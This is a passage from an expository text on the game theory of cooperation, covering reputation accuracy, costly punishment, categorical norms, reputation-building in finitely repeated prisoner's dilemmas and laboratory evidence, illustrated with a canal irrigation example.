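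Let *q* measure how accurate reputations are, from 0 when people assign them at random to 1 when they are always right. The conditions for stable cooperation are then

refusing help: q × benefit of help > cost of helping

doing harm: q × (benefit of help + harm inflicted) > cost of helping or cost of harming, whichever is larger

The threat of harm makes a bad reputation worse to have, so it can sustain cooperation when reputations are less accurate. But mistakes also do more damage, because some of the people harmed did nothing to deserve a bad reputation.

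Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example in which helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 2 to the recipient, while harming takes 0.5 from the person who does it and 2 from the victim. Refusing help is the best stable rule whenever *q* is above 0.50. Doing harm is best only between about 0.43 and 0.50. Below that, the population would be better off if nobody helped or harmed anyone. If 10 per cent of reputations are wrong (a *q* of 0.8), a person earns an average of 0.90 from one turn at giving and one at receiving when people refuse help, but only 0.65 when they do harm. If harming takes 2.5 from the victim instead of 2, it is not the better choice at any value of *q*.

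Ohtsuki and colleagues assumed that observers always see correctly what a person did. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, lets some refusals pass for help, because people who refuse to help have good reason to disguise it. With the same costs and benefits, and no other errors, punishing by refusing help sustains cooperation only if observers detect more than half of all selfish refusals. With the threat of harm, they need to detect only a quarter. The harm is also rare, because missed violations can only make people's reputations better than they deserve.

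*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) extends the comparison to five ways information can go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Effect on cooperation | Does the threat of harm help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act, so the old reputation stays | None | Not needed |
| Nobody knows the other person's reputation | Harder to sustain | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | Harder to sustain | Yes |
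| Observers assign a reputation at random | Harder to sustain | No |
| Someone tries to help but fails | Harder to sustain | No |

Kim and Murase explain the surprising first result by pointing out that when observers see fewer acts, each reputation lasts longer and matters more, which exactly offsets the lower chance that an act is seen. This holds only if everyone shares the same opinions and people stay in the group long enough for their reputations to change. For the second kind of error, the best rule is to treat people with unknown reputations as good and harm only those whose reputations are definitely bad.

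The last row matters most for the canal. Execution errors, such as an unlatched gate, give conditional cooperators bad reputations, and harming them then wastes resources because they would have cooperated anyway. Withholding help is safer when accidents are common, and harm is more useful when the main problem is that thieves go unnoticed.

These models leave out committed defectors. Everyone in the population follows the same rule, so bad reputations come only from errors. If 20 per cent of the farmers were committed defectors, their neighbours would repeatedly use up resources to harm them without changing the defectors' behaviour. Refusing to help them would save the resources that helping takes. Harm that uses up the punisher's resources therefore makes most sense as a threat to strategic players, who will seldom make anyone carry it out. It is a poor response to someone who already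 looks like a committed defector, unless it physically prevents further violations.

### Adjusting help to the probability

Replacing a partner is an all-or-nothing decision, but people can also give more help to those they trust more. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, build a simulated player that does this, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

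own payoff + (other's payoff × probability that the other follows the same rule)

Suppose a player can pay 1 to give someone else 3. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives if the probability is above one third, because only then is 3 times the probability more than 1. At a probability of 0.9, it would pay up to 2.7 to provide the same benefit. With several other people, it multiplies each person's benefit by the probability for that person and adds the results.

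Bayes' rule gives the probability. The main simulations also include selfish players, who care only about their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's payoff as much as their own. The selfish players behave like committed defectors whenever cooperating would lower their own payoff. A Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a probability of 0.50 that a new partner follows the same rule, and divides the rest equally among the other types. It also allows for execution errors, which happen 2.5 per cent of the time.

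A refusal at the first meeting cuts the probability from 0.50 to about 0.02, so the help stops. If the partner has already given twice, the same refusal leaves the probability almost unchanged, at about 0.66, and the help continues. After two gifts, an accident explains a refusal much better than selfishness does. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance people attach to first impressions.

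The calculation also accounts for retaliation. To recognise retaliation, a player needs to estimate what the other player believes about them, which could lead to endless guesses about guesses. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what an outsider would believe after seeing only the events that both players saw.

A simulation of evolution tested the rule. Ten players met in randomly generated games, with benefits averaging five times the costs, and the more successful types became more common over many generations. When pairs met only once or twice and nobody else was watching, selfish players took over. With three or more meetings, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type. In nine-round games, they outcompeted selfish players as long as execution errors stayed below 30 per cent.

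In other simulations, each pair met only once, but everyone could watch. Bayesian Reciprocators still did well with execution errors of more than 20 per cent, but selfish players took over once observation errors reached 7.5 per cent. An execution error misleads all observers in the same way, but an observation error leaves them with different beliefs without their realising it, so a refusal that seems justified to one looks selfish to another.

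Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also entered the Bayesian Reciprocator in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against simpler strategies. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if it scored well and otherwise switches. The simpler cooperative strategies broke down when execution errors exceeded 10 per cent, while the Bayesian Reciprocator remained the most successful type at two to three times that rate.

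The simulations are good evidence that adjusting help to a probability can survive competition, at least under favourable conditions. The populations were small, and the Bayesian Reciprocator's list of possible types included every type it would meet, whereas real observers may face kinds of people they haven't thought of. Another drawback is that the Bayesian Reciprocator values only those who follow its own rule, so once it identifies an altruist, it has no reason to help that person, who has never done anything wrong. It can also only withhold help, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave costly punishment to future work.

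### Why group sanctions attach to categories of act

A farmer can stop guarding a thief's water without consulting anyone. But a farmer who confronts the thief alone may start a feud, while twenty farmers can do it safely. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why norms are categorical* that sanctions that require people to act together can't depend on each witness's private judgement of a matter of degree. Their main example is chemical weapons. Governments threaten to punish any ruler who uses them, even though a ruler who kills far more people with ordinary weapons may face no sanction.

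Suppose two witnesses must each decide whether to confront a thief. Each gets 4 if they both confront the thief or both stay home. If only one confronts the thief, that witness gets 0 and the other gets 2. With these payoffs, which Hoffman and colleagues use as an example, confronting the thief is worthwhile only if the other witness is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

Suppose the village norm is to confront anyone whose probability of being a committed defector is above 0.40. Each witness makes a private estimate, which may be off by up to 0.10 in either direction. Under this norm, a witness whose estimate is 0.41 should confront the person. But the other witness's estimate is almost as likely to be below 0.40 as above it, so the first witness can't count on the other's help and stays home.

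A witness needs an estimate of about 0.44 to be two-thirds sure that the other's is above 0.40. The other witness can work this out, and won't confront anyone on an estimate below 0.44 either. Each now needs an estimate of about 0.47 to be sure enough of the other, and the cut-off keeps rising until nobody confronts anyone. If confronting alone were less risky, so that a chance below one half that the other would join in was enough, the cut-off would fall instead, until the witnesses confronted everybody. The cut-offs drifted this way in Hoffman and colleagues' evolutionary simulations. More accurate estimates don't solve the problem, because some witnesses will still be close to the cut-off.

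A norm against a category of act avoids this. Suppose the norm is to confront anyone who opened a gate on another farmer's turn. Farmers open gates out of turn 20 per cent of the time, and each witness is wrong about whether it happened 5 per cent of the time. A witness who saw an open gate can be 79 per cent sure that the other witness saw it too, so she goes to confront the farmer. A witness who saw no open gate puts the chance that the other saw one at about 6 per cent, so she stays home, and neither has a reason to depart from the norm.

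The argument has limits. A scale with a few clear steps can work if the payoffs are suitable. With ten levels of harm and reports that are off by at most one level, a cut-off is stable if the minimum chance that a witness needs of the other acting is between one third and two thirds. When moderate harm is much more common than extreme harm, a particular cut-off may be possible even on a continuous scale, but the payoffs determine where it falls, which may not be where the group would want it. Categories are also easier to notice and describe, which may partly explain why they are popular. Hoffman and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains norms such as the one on chemical weapons, where the stakes are high and governments deliberate carefully.

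People can avoid this problem with sanctions they can impose alone, but only if nobody judges them for it. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of choosing a partner, so a farmer could use the cut-off of 0.40 to decide whom to guard water with. Under the norms Ohtsuki and colleagues studied, however, anyone who refuses to help a person with a good reputation gets a bad one. A farmer who privately doubts a well-regarded neighbour may therefore keep helping, because refusing would look selfish to everyone else.

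Gossip can bring people's opinions into agreement. In a model by Ohtsuki and colleagues, errors could destroy cooperation when people formed separate opinions, but cooperation recovered if they sampled one another's opinions often enough. However, people in that model agree on a label, good or bad, rather than a probability. Gossip makes coordinated punishment possible when everyone ends up calling the same farmer a thief and knows that the others do too. It is much less useful when each listener hears a slightly different story and privately adjusts an estimate, because small private differences are enough to undo a cut-off. People with a grudge also have a reason to exaggerate. Hoffman and colleagues think pooling private evidence can support a cut-off only if the parties can credibly commit to sharing everything they know.

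A public verdict is more dependable because villagers who have all heard the same ruling do not have to guess what their neighbours believe. The judge acts alone, and so can weigh need against greed as a matter of degree. In Mula, the judge could set a fine without wondering whether another witness would have chosen the same one. A conviction also gave the village a category to use later, since a person either had been convicted before or had not.

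## Checking a sanction when the same people keep meeting

The rule for replacing a partner took each person's behaviour as fixed, but a strategic player's behaviour depends on the rule. If a farmer keeps any partner whose probability of being a committed defector is below 0.40, and one theft after years of good conduct would raise that probability only to 0.30, a strategic partner who knows this can steal once and keep the partnership. After choosing a sanction, the observer therefore also needs to work out what a strategic player who expected it would do, and recalculate the posterior assuming they do it. If the observer would then no longer want to carry out the sanction, strategic players have no reason to fear it.

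This is easiest to follow in a prisoner's dilemma where both players know in advance which round is the last. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) ran an experiment in which each player got 800 points if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1,000 and the other player got nothing.

A strategic player defects in the last round because there is no later round in which the other player could respond. Both players can foresee this, and nothing they do in the round before can change it, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two strategic players who each know the other is strategic therefore earn 3,500 points each over ten rounds, when they could have earned 8,000.

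People in experiments usually cooperate to some extent in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that strategic players can also cooperate if one of them thinks the other might be a conditional cooperator who plays tit-for-tat. A strategic player then has a reason to cooperate, which is to protect a reputation for being that type, even if the reputation is false.

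### Two rounds, then three

Suppose 40 per cent of a population are conditional cooperators, the rest are strategic players, and each pair plays two rounds. Conditional cooperators cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's first move. Strategic players always defect in the second round, but their first-round choice is harder. Defecting against a cooperating partner earns an extra 200 points immediately. However, a conditional cooperator will then defect in the second round, so the strategic player earns 350 points in that round instead of 1,000, a loss of 650. A strategic partner would defect in the second round either way.

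So if other strategic players cooperate in the first round, a player who defects gains 200 points but has a 0.40 chance of losing 650, an average loss of 260. Cooperating is therefore better, and it remains better as long as the chance of that loss is above 200/650, or about 0.31.

Because both kinds of player cooperate in the first round, seeing a partner do so leaves the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator at 0.40. A first-round defection would reduce it to zero. Forgiving such a defection seems harmless only because nobody defects in the first round. If conditional cooperators did forgive it, every strategic player would defect, since doing so would gain 200 points with no penalty.

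If only 20 per cent are conditional cooperators, the expected loss from defecting is 130 points, which is less than the gain. The strategic players therefore all defect from the start, so cooperating in the first round proves that a player is a conditional cooperator, whereas in the other population it is no evidence of that.

Even at 40 per cent, strategic players cooperate only if they expect it of one another. If they all expect the others to defect from the start, that is an equilibrium as well. Cooper and colleagues give a formula for the share of conditional cooperators above which it stops being one. With their payoffs, it is

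350 / (350 + 450 × (number of rounds − 1))

The 350 is what a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects, and the 450 is how much more each player earns in a round when both cooperate than when both defect. The share falls from 0.44 for two rounds to 0.28 for three and 0.08 for ten.

A third round also lets strategic players imitate conditional cooperators when there are too few conditional cooperators to sustain imitation over two rounds. Suppose again that 20 per cent of players are conditional cooperators, who now stop cooperating for good once a partner defects. In one equilibrium, some strategic players defect in the first round and others cooperate at first. The table shows what happens in a pair for as long as both players cooperate.

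| Round | Probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator | Strategic players who cooperate | Probability after the partner cooperates | Probability after the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 44% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 61% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Out of every 100 players, 20 are conditional cooperators and 80 are strategic. About 35 of the strategic players also cooperate in the first round, so a player who cooperates in that round has a 20/55, or 0.36, probability of being a conditional cooperator. About 21 of those 35 cooperate again in the second round, which raises the probability to 20/41, or 0.49, for a player who has cooperated in both. Defecting at once and waiting are both worth about 1,406 points to a strategic player over the whole game, so strategic players have no reason to prefer either.

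The probability rises only because some strategic players defect before the last round. If they all cooperated until then, nobody would learn anything from their cooperation.

### Why a small doubt is enough in a long game

Kreps and colleagues proved a more general result. In their version, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector gets *a*, more than 1, and the victim gets *b*, less than 0. Column is a strategic player. Row is probably one too, but Column thinks there is a small probability, *q*, that Row can only play tit-for-tat.

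1. If Row does something that a tit-for-tat player would never do, both players know that Row is strategic. Backward induction then applies, and both earn 0 from that point on.
2. After Column defects, a strategic Row therefore defects in the next round. Cooperating would give Row away.
3. Column can always cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. With *n* rounds left, this earns at least *qn* + *b*. The first part is the reward if Row plays tit-for-tat, and the second allows for one round as the victim if Row doesn't. If Column has just defected, the minimum is *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*, because winning Row back takes a round.
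4. A strategic Row can imitate tit-for-tat exactly. The two players' totals then never differ by more than *a* − *b*, so Row can count on at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.
5. If Row defects while Column is cooperating, Row earns *a* and then nothing. If Row cooperates, the worst outcome is *b* now, followed by the minimum from step 4 with one round fewer. Cooperating is better whenever *n* is greater than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

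With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and *q* = 0.10, the last formula gives 72. A strategic Row with more than 72 rounds to go will not defect first. Column has little reason to defect either, since Row retaliates every time. Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and *q*, but not on the length of the game, so nearly all of a 1,000-round game can be cooperative.

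The proof guarantees little unless the doubt is quite large or the game is very long. Setting *q* to 0.01 raises the figure from 72 to 702. But Kreps and colleagues point out that these limits are loose. If Column were certain that Row played tit-for-tat, Column would defect only in the last round, yet their formula would still allow defections to begin ten rounds from the end.

Imitation can sustain cooperation even when it fools nobody. Suppose Column secretly knows that Row is strategic, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps up the imitation in case Column believes it, and Column plays along because Column benefits from cooperation. Similarly, a neighbour may keep treating someone as trustworthy without believing that they are.

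Kreps and colleagues also consider the case where each player suspects that the other might really prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. Cooperation can again last until near the end of the game, but it is no longer guaranteed, because it also requires each player to expect the other to start by cooperating.

### What one defection proves

Cooperation collapses after one defection because a tit-for-tat player never defects first. In the terms used for the canal, *c* is zero, so a single violation rules out a conditional cooperator. The model has no committed defectors, so the violator must be a strategic player who would have cooperated with more rounds left. The partner stops cooperating because neither of them can keep imitating a tit-for-tat player. The sanction is severe even though the posterior probability of committed defection is zero.

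Accidents make it harder to judge whether someone is a committed defector. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the example of a creditor whose payment hasn't arrived. The debtor may have forgotten, the cheque may be lost in the post, or the debtor may never have meant to pay. In Schmidt's version of the reputation model, a random move sometimes replaces the one a player intended, so no single act is enough to show what kind of person someone is. The creditor may offer a reminder or a grace period to a debtor with a good record but not to one with a bad record.

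How much an accident rate matters depends on what strategic players are doing at the time. If everyone who means to cooperate in the three-round game defects by accident 5 per cent of the time, and strategies stay the same, the probability that a partner who defects in the first round is a conditional cooperator rises from zero to 0.02. The increase is small because so many strategic players defect on purpose in that round. Early in a very long game, no strategic player means to defect, so a defection is probably an accident and should barely change the other player's opinion of the defector.

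Overlooking every early defection would still invite deliberate ones, as in Green and Porter's cartel. Cooper and colleagues see a similar weakness in their own model. Strategic players cooperate in it because they might be punished, but a conditional cooperator who suspects that a defection was a mistake may have no reason to punish it.

One solution is to take away the gain from defecting without ending the relationship. In the two-round game, a lone defector who has to hand over more than 200 points would have done better to cooperate. The partner can then accept the excuse and continue the relationship. Making a thief pay for the stolen water, as the court in Mula did, similarly reduces the gain from theft.

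### When partners can leave

So far the players have been unable to change partners. If a cheat can find a new partner who knows nothing about the past, losing the old one may be no punishment. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, ask how cooperation could survive under these conditions. People meet at random without knowing each other's history, and each pair decides whether to stay together. Some people care only about today, so they act like committed defectors. The rest are patient enough that cooperation is possible.

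In Ghosh and Ray's model, relationships begin with a testing phase and become fully cooperative only if the test goes well. Losing a partner is a punishment because the player has to go through testing again with someone else. The short-sighted players are essential, because without them there would be nothing to test for. If everyone were known to be patient, each new pair would agree to skip the test, and players would lose nothing by leaving a partner.

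In a made-up example, two farmers who trust each other fully earn 6 each per season. If one cheats a trusting partner, the cheater earns 10 that season, the partner loses 14, and the partnership ends. If both cheat, neither earns anything. New partners can begin with a cautious season in which so little is at stake that nobody gains or loses much. A short-sighted partner cheats even then, and the other farmer leaves.

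Suppose half the people looking for a partner are patient. Trusting a stranger immediately would earn 3 and lose 7 on average, so farmers begin cautiously. A patient farmer who cheats then needs an average of two cautious seasons to find another patient partner, so cheating earns 10 every third season, or 3.3 a season, compared with 6 for staying honest.

If 80 per cent are patient instead, farmers still need the cautious season, even though trusting a stranger at once earns 4.8 and loses 2.8 on average. If they skip it, a patient farmer can cheat somebody new every season and earn an average of 8. Nobody then has a reason to be a good partner, because good partners are so easy to replace.

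Ghosh and Ray find that the effect of greater patience depends on its form. In the example, raising the share of patient people destroys cooperation, but making the patient people care more about later seasons would help to protect it, because they would put more weight on the partnership they would lose by cheating. In this setting, a moderate share of defectors makes exclusion a harsher sanction without anyone deciding to be harsher. Exclusion would also deter cheating if strangers could see a cheat's record.

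Experiments support the idea that the freedom to choose relationships separates people, though they don't test whether short-sighted players are necessary. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, review two of them. Schneider and Weber let players choose how long to stay with a partner. Conditional cooperators were more likely to make long commitments, and long relationships produced more cooperation when players chose them than when the experimenters imposed equally long ones. Hauk and Nagel offered a safe payment, worth more than mutual defection, to anyone who preferred not to play. Those who played cooperated much more than players who had no choice. However, cooperation was no higher overall when everyone who stayed out was counted, and it was lower when both players had to agree to take part.

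### Testing the beliefs in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the reputation model with a lending game. One borrower faced eight lenders in turn. Each lender knew how the earlier loans had turned out and decided whether to lend. If the lender made the loan, the borrower then repaid or defaulted. The experimenters set the payoffs so that most borrowers earned more by defaulting, while a small known proportion earned more by repaying. In theory, the borrowers who preferred to default should repay the early loans and default increasingly often on later ones.

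After many repetitions, subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicted, but they repaid more often and for longer. Their behaviour would fit the theory if lenders had privately added 0.17 to the announced probability that a borrower preferred to repay. Camerer and Weigelt call this a "homemade" prior. Subjects may well bring such beliefs to the experiment, since some people do repay when they could get away with defaulting. But the 0.17 was chosen afterwards to fit the data, so it is weak support for the theory. Schmidt fitted several modified versions of the theory to data from different experiments. Some fitted well, but the size of the adjustment they needed followed no consistent pattern.

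A better test is to change what players believe. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller did this by sometimes replacing the human partner with a computer that played tit-for-tat. Each subject made 200 choices.

| Partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Same partner for ten rounds, with a 50% chance that it is the computer | Highest |
| Same partner for ten rounds, always a person | Middle |
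| Same partner for ten rounds, with a 0.1% chance that it is the computer | Middle, not reliably different from the row above |
| New person every round | Lowest |

Subjects therefore cooperated more when they thought they were more likely to meet a conditional cooperator, as the theory requires. Cooperation also fell towards the end of a game, as expected. By the last of the 20 ten-round games, more than 60 per cent of subjects in each of the three groups with lasting partners cooperated in the first round, but fewer than 10 per cent did in the tenth.

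But subjects evidently didn't need the computer to hope for a cooperative partner. Those who knew that their lasting partner was a person cooperated less than those with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer, but still more than those who met someone new every round. Even in this last group, who had no reputation to build, cooperation did not die out. Andreoni and Miller conclude that the population contains a significant number of altruists. The published version, *Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1993), adds that the believed chance of meeting an altruist may be no different from the actual chance, whereas in Kreps and colleagues' model the belief could be false.

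The theory is much worse at predicting how beliefs change within a game. Cooper and colleagues had 30 pairs play ten rounds with the payoffs given earlier. In the equilibrium they tested, cooperation starts at almost 70 per cent and falls below 10 per cent by the fifth round, because the remaining cooperators become more credible only if strategic players stop cooperating. Actual cooperation stayed above 50 per cent through the ninth round. Almost a quarter of players still cooperated in the tenth, which no strategic player should do. Only three of the 30 pairs behaved consistently with the theory throughout.

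Part of the trouble is that people take time to learn the game. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one in which people played up to 30 games, each with a new partner. Games lasted four or eight rounds. Each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy version, a lone defector got 63 and the victim got 22. In the hard version, they got 87 and 5.

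For each version, Embrey and colleagues calculated how likely a partner must be to cooperate conditionally, rather than always defect, to make starting cooperatively worthwhile. In the easy eight-round game, cooperating throughout with a conditional cooperator earns 72 more than always defecting (408 versus 336). Trying to cooperate once with someone who always defects loses 17. The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of meeting a conditional cooperator is 17/89, or 0.19.

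| Game | Probability needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle rows are the most informative because one game is twice as long as the other, but both need the same probability of meeting a conditional cooperator. First-round cooperation did not differ reliably between them. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation because a smaller chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is enough, rather than because people find it harder to reason back from a more distant end.

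Players also learned to treat a defection as final. In the new experiment, 60 per cent of play in the first game fitted a pattern of cooperating up to some round, or until anyone defected, and defecting from then on. This rose to 85 per cent by the last game. The change explains why earlier researchers disagreed about the effect of experience. In Andreoni and Miller's games between people, the first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5 on average, because subjects stopped defecting at random early on. Once players have settled into the pattern, they begin to defect earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Kagel and McGee found a reason for this shift in the discussions of subjects who played in teams of two. Teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering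 that the opponents might be planning the same thing.

The 1982 model covers a single repeated game between two players, so it leaves out whatever they learned from earlier partners. Embrey and colleagues found that subjects' beliefs changed a good deal from one game to the next as they met different people. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects directly what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally accurate, with some systematic errors, but varied substantially from person to person.

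Some cooperation may not be imitation. Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Players initially began defecting earlier in each successive game, but cooperation mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a lot of money. Cox and colleagues tried to remove the uncertainty that reputation-building depends on by showing players how their partners had behaved in an earlier game. If cooperation depended on that uncertainty, it should have fallen, but it rose.

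## Judging strangers from a few observed actions

Partners who keep meeting can respond to a defection in the next round. A trader who deals with a stranger at a fair may never see that person again, so cooperation has to depend on what later partners learn about how each of them behaved. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) work out when a little information about a stranger's past is enough to sustain cooperation.

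In their model, members of a very large population are paired at random in every round. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, each player sees *k* randomly drawn examples of the partner's past actions toward other people, much like hearing accurate but incomplete gossip. Players don't see how those other people acted, and they base their choice only on the number of defections they saw.

Players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + *g* and the victim gets −*l*. A player therefore gains *g* by defecting on a cooperator and saves *l* by defecting on someone who defects. On this scale, the ten-round game that Cooper and colleagues used has a *g* of 0.44 and an *l* of 0.78.

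Nearly everyone in the population is a strategic player, but a tiny share are committed players, who follow a fixed rule regardless of what it earns them. Committed players include more than committed defectors. One might defect half the time, for example.

Even a very small share of committed players changes which outcomes strategic players can sustain. Without committed players, strategic players can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. One way is for anyone who meets a defector to defect on everybody from then on, so that people cooperate to avoid starting a collapse of cooperation. But a single person who always defects will start the collapse anyway, and players who know that such people exist will suspect it has already begun, even if they haven't met a defector yet.

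### How two observed actions can sustain cooperation

Cooperation can survive when *g* is less than *l* and players see at least two actions. Strategic players cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more. After seeing one, only some of them defect.

Heller and Mohlin give an example in which *g* is 1, *l* is 3, players see two actions, and committed players choose at random. One in six strategic players then defects after seeing a single defection. The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that 1 per cent of the population are committed players.

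| Defections seen | Probability that the partner is a committed player | Gain from defecting now | Later cost of defecting | Strategic players who defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.33 | None |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | One in six |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1.33 | All |

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. A committed player shows exactly one defection in two actions half the time. A strategic player does so only 1 per cent of the time, because strategic players defect only on partners with a blemished record. The likelihood ratio is 50 and the prior odds that a player is committed are 1 to 99, so the posterior probability is about one third.

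A partner who has been seen to defect once has a one in six chance of defecting now, because a third of such partners are committed players and those defect half the time. Defecting gains 1 if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects, so the expected gain is 1.33.

The later loss comes from people who see the defection. On average, two future partners will see any given action. Each has a one in six chance of responding to a defection by defecting, which lowers the player's payoff by 4, from 1 to −3, so the expected loss is also 1.33. After seeing a stranger defect once, a player therefore does equally well by defecting or cooperating, and two people with the same evidence can treat the same stranger differently without either making a mistake.

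Some players have to punish a single defection while others overlook it. If everyone overlooked it, a player could defect occasionally with almost no risk, because hardly anyone would see that player defect twice. If everyone punished it, each defection would provoke about two more, and defection would spread through the population. The share of players who punish single defections corrects itself, because they earn more than the others when there are too few of them and less when there are too many.

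Seeing only one action is not enough to sustain cooperation if the temptation to defect is large. Even someone who always defects then shows only one defection, which some partners don't punish. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can survive here only if *g* is below both 1 and *l*. Cooperation is never guaranteed, however, because it is also an equilibrium for all strategic players to always defect.

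### Why cooperation fails when *g* exceeds *l*

If *g* is instead 2.3 and *l* is 1.7, defecting on a cooperator gains more than defecting on a defector, and either choice reduces later payoffs by the same amount. A player who is going to defect on anyone should therefore choose the partners most likely to cooperate, those with clean records.

People are then more tempted to defect against a partner with a good reputation than against one with a bad reputation. Someone who always defects gains in every encounter, and partners treat that person at least as well as they treat anyone else. Strategic players never gain by cooperating, so they all defect, no matter how many past actions people can see.

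Heller and Mohlin prove this for players who ignore their own history and the date. In a more conventional model, where players see a partner's latest actions and care less about later rounds, they show only that full cooperation is impossible when *g* is greater than *l*. When *g* is smaller, cooperation can survive if players give each round more than *l*/(*l* + 1) of the weight of the previous one, which is 0.75 in the example where *l* is 3.

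When the same two people keep playing, a larger *l* makes cooperation harder because people lose more by trusting the wrong person. But among strangers, a larger *l* helps cooperation because it gives people a reason to withhold it from those with bad records.

Experiments give this some support. In several experiments where *g* equalled *l* and subjects saw three to six of a partner's past actions, they cooperated 50 to 75 per cent of the time. Gong and Yang set *g* at 0.8 and *l* at 0.4 and found only 30 to 50 per cent cooperation, although their subjects saw ten past actions and also what the partner had known at the time. Heller and Mohlin knew of no other experiment in which *g* and *l* differed. Comparisons between laboratories are weak evidence, and a better test would change only *g* and *l* within a single experiment. Across the experiments, subjects defected more on partners whom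 they had seen defect more often.

### Large groups with no records

In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study large groups that have no records and whose members can't recognise one another. Each member is either a strategic player or a "bad type", which in a prisoner's dilemma means a committed defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that as the group grows, strategic players almost always defect, however patient they are.

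The proof compares a strategic player with a bad type. If one strategic player starts to defect all the time, the group behaves exactly as it would if it contained one more bad type. When 20 bad types are about as likely as 21, the other players can't tell that anything unusual has happened, so they can hardly punish the defector. A strategic player's payoff must therefore be nearly as high as a bad type's, or the player would gain by switching to constant defection. But a bad type gets a higher payoff in every round in which the strategic player cooperates, so those rounds must be rare.

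The theorem has three conditions:

- Players are anonymous, meaning that a person's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose each action.
- The number of bad types is uncertain in a smooth way, so that any number is about as likely as the next one up. This holds if each person independently has the same chance of being a bad type.
- The bad types' action always earns more than any other action taken in the same round. Defection does so in a prisoner's dilemma with random partners.

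Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula also gives an upper limit on how much a group of a given size can cooperate. If *g* and *l* are both 1 and each person has a 20 per cent chance of being a committed defector, strategic players in an anonymous group of 100 can cooperate at most about 39 per cent of the time. In a group of 10,000, the limit is 4 per cent. But if a huge group contains only one committed defector on average, the formula gives no limit in this game. A group must have dozens of committed defectors before the result rules out much cooperation, so the paper's title, "A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel", exaggerates a little.

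The second condition also matters, because if everyone knew that there were exactly 20 committed defectors, a twenty-first habitual defector would have to be a strategic player, and the group could threaten to respond.

The theorem also applies to cartels. If some firms don't know that the others are colluding and produce their usual output, total profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows, at least when demand is linear.

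The result is much weaker when people know who their partners are. They can then stop cooperating with those who have cheated them and continue with everyone else, which works however many committed defectors there are. But this requires great patience in a large group, because two people may not meet again for a long time. Heller and Mohlin's records also remove anonymity, since each player learns something about the partner before acting.

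Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, consider groups that can reward or punish particular people. If committed defectors never contribute to a public good, a large population can provide it through voluntary contributions if it can fine people who don't contribute, but not if it can only pay those who do.

### When the observed defector was punishing someone

In Heller and Mohlin's two-action example, two thirds of the partners with one observed defection are strategic players who defected because they had seen something bad about the person they were facing. Surprisingly, cooperation can become impossible if observers also see what the other side had done, even though this information would presumably help them judge such players better.

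Suppose *g* is 2.4 and *l* is 3. Players who see only their partner's past actions can sustain cooperation, because *g* is less than *l*. Now suppose they see what both players did in each past encounter.

1. Defecting on a cooperator gains 2.4, and each later partner who defects in response costs the defector 4. To deter lone defections, each one has to provoke at least 0.6 more on average.
2. The people who respond usually become lone defectors themselves, because the partner they are punishing usually cooperates. Their own records now invite punishment.
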